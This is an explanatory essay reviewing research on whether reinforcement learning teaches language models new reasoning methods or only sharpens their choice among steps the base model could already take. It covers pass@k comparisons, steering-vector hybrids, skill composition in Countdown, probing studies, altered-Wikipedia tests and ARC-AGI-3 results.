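In this later stage, called reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer a program can check. The program scores each solution 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. Any method it uses afterwards must have either appeared in the attempts of the base model, which has learned only to predict text, or developed during reinforcement learning.

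To distinguish between these, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A trained model can score higher than its base model on this measure when k is small and lower when k is large. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 50 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 25.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, however, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, so its average is 96 per cent,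 while the trained model's average can't exceed 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

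With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number after faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest school problems it could solve, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test. Their further claim, that all the reasoning of the trained models already exists in the base models, is less well supported, because they checked what probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions for only two problems.

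It is also debatable whether a base model already has a strategy that it uses successfully only once in a thousand attempts. The model can evidently write each step and sometimes combines them, but it cannot reliably choose them. Such a solution would also be hard to reinforce, because it has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in eight attempts, a common number per problem in these experiments. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training stays within the base model's limits, and argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond them.

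### Knowing how and knowing when

If reinforcement learning mainly improves the choice of steps, it should be possible to get much of its benefit by making those choices for the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid that does this:

1. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories according to its activations. The categories are meant to capture operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
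2. For each category, they found a vector that makes the base model write that kind of step when they add it to the residual stream.
3. They ran both models on the same text. Where the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they disagreed, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the base model continued with that category's vector added.

They tried this on models trained by reinforcement learning and on distilled models, which learn by imitating solutions from a stronger model. These are the results for two models derived from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

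| Training | Problems | Base model (%) | Hybrid (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | School word problems | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Competition mathematics | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Distillation | School word problems | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| Distillation | Competition mathematics | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the difference between base and trained models after reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent after distillation. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers added a vector at only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. When they chose the category at random in two of the pairs, the hybrid recovered only 20 to 28 per cent. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation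 can apparently add methods.

The paper's title overstates its results, however. The smallest models raise the average, and with 7 and 32 billion weights the hybrids recovered only about 50 to 60 per cent of the difference on the harder mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the vectors to reproduce the stronger model's next tokens, so the vectors may add something that the base model lacked. The hybrid can't choose steps by itself, because the trained model has to read every token. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could also mean they didn't find the right vectors.

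### New combinations of old skills

A model that can already perform individual steps might still learn new ways to combine them. In the number game Countdown, a player must reach a target using given numbers. From 3, 5, 8 and 2, we can make 48 as (3 + 5) × (8 − 2), or 33 as 3 + (5 × (8 − 2)). The first expression calculates two pairs separately and multiplies the results, while the second nests one calculation inside another.

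In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked which of these structures models learned during reinforcement learning. The trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and used structures that were absent from it. They learned the evenly divided expressions first and remained unreliable on those that, like our second example, put the deepest calculation on the right. A model writes from left to right, so it may have to write "3 +" before it has worked out what follows.

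Models did less well in other experiments. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned two mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

The contents of the training problems may explain much of the difference. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, models trained on these pairs scored 69 per cent with 4 billion weights and 78 per cent with 30 billion, compared with 40 and 58 per cent for models trained on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that training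 on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

It isn't clear whether combined problems are enough by themselves. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small algebra problems helped a great deal if the model had first imitated solutions to chains of two. Without those examples, the training didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the separate parts. According to the paper, this conflicts with a 2025 result by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. A model that never completes a chain gets no reward, so the outcome may depend on whether the first chains are short enough to solve by luck.

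### What changes inside the model

All these experiments infer strategies from what models write. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026), Nagar and Tan looked at activations before, during and after reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to list every position. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Before training, the models chose the best move at most 8 per cent of the time, even when software forced the required answer format. After training, they did so 27 to 76 per cent of the time.

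Before any training, probes could already detect with perfect accuracy whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. They were less accurate at detecting strategic situations, such as having to block an opponent, and at identifying boards that were rotations or reflections of one another. Training changed none of these scores by more than 0.005, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did make the stage of the game much more prominent relative to other information in the middle layers. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt, rather than by developing strategic concepts.

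There is good evidence that the models had a limited grasp of the game. When a board was rotated or reflected, they chose the corresponding move little more than half the time. When the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of in words, the best model's score dropped from 73 to 44 per cent. But knowing the turn and the stage of the game isn't enough to find the best move. The models also did about as well on boards with no rotated or reflected version in the training set, so they weren't just recalling positions.

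The method may also have missed the strategy, because Nagar and Tan took their readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that their probes would miss the need to block if the model worked it out while writing. Their patching experiment shows that late layers hold the decision when the model gives its answer, but not how the model reached it. When they replaced the state in those layers with one from another board, the model gave the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the state came from an unrelated board.

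### Familiar problems with unfamiliar names

Changing a familiar problem can reveal whether a model is recalling its answer. Kambhampati disguised planning problems, but a model may fail on a disguised problem because the words are strange. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the altered text as natural as possible. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the new details consistent. For example, if the original mentioned fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

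A model that reads the text and applies a general method should do equally well on the original and altered questions, while one that recalls the original answer should give it to the altered question too. None of the nine models fitted either description. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, but when models got these questions wrong, they gave the original answer only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time.

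Some of the drop has nothing to do with reasoning. Accuracy also fell by up to 9 points on questions that only required finding an answer stated in the text. Unfamiliar names and dates apparently make a passage harder to use, even when the question involves no calculation. Written reasoning didn't remove the problem. In one pair of related models, the version that reasoned in writing scored 15 points higher than the other on the original articles and 12.6 points higher on the altered ones, so it depended slightly more on familiarity.

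The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent over all the questions. A score of 92 per cent is far too high for the model to have recalled its answers, because the details of the questions were newly invented. But the drop suggests that the procedures in the weights are not fully separate from the facts and names that appeared with them in training.

### Games without instructions

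When an article is altered, the method of answering is still familiar. The method is harder to recognise in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover by trial what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize reports that the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. Astra got that score with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the text a model keeps in view. The gap suggests that success depends heavily on how a model keeps and uses its record of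 what it has already tried.

ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so the rules of a particular game should not be in a model's weights. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the rules down in compact form as it discovered them. It then had to use those rules to choose its moves, much as the model in our first example used the letters it had written. At least in this case, a model assembled a procedure during generation that training had not stored.

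This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model stores programs and a prompt only fetches the right one. It is compatible with Chollet's later view that models recombine stored programs. The weights may contain a general routine for unfamiliar games, such as trying an action, noting what changed, guessing a rule and testing it. With such a routine, a model can produce programs that its weights don't contain.

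We don't know where that routine came from. Astra may have learned it from descriptions of experiments and puzzles in its training text, or from reinforcement learning on similar games, which developers could have built after seeing the public examples. Outsiders can't repeat Yue's or Venhoff's comparisons on Astra because they don't have access to its base model. An open model would allow a better test. Researchers could remove every demonstration of a method from its training text, then check whether reinforcement learning still produced the method and whether the base model had ever used it in thousands of attempts.
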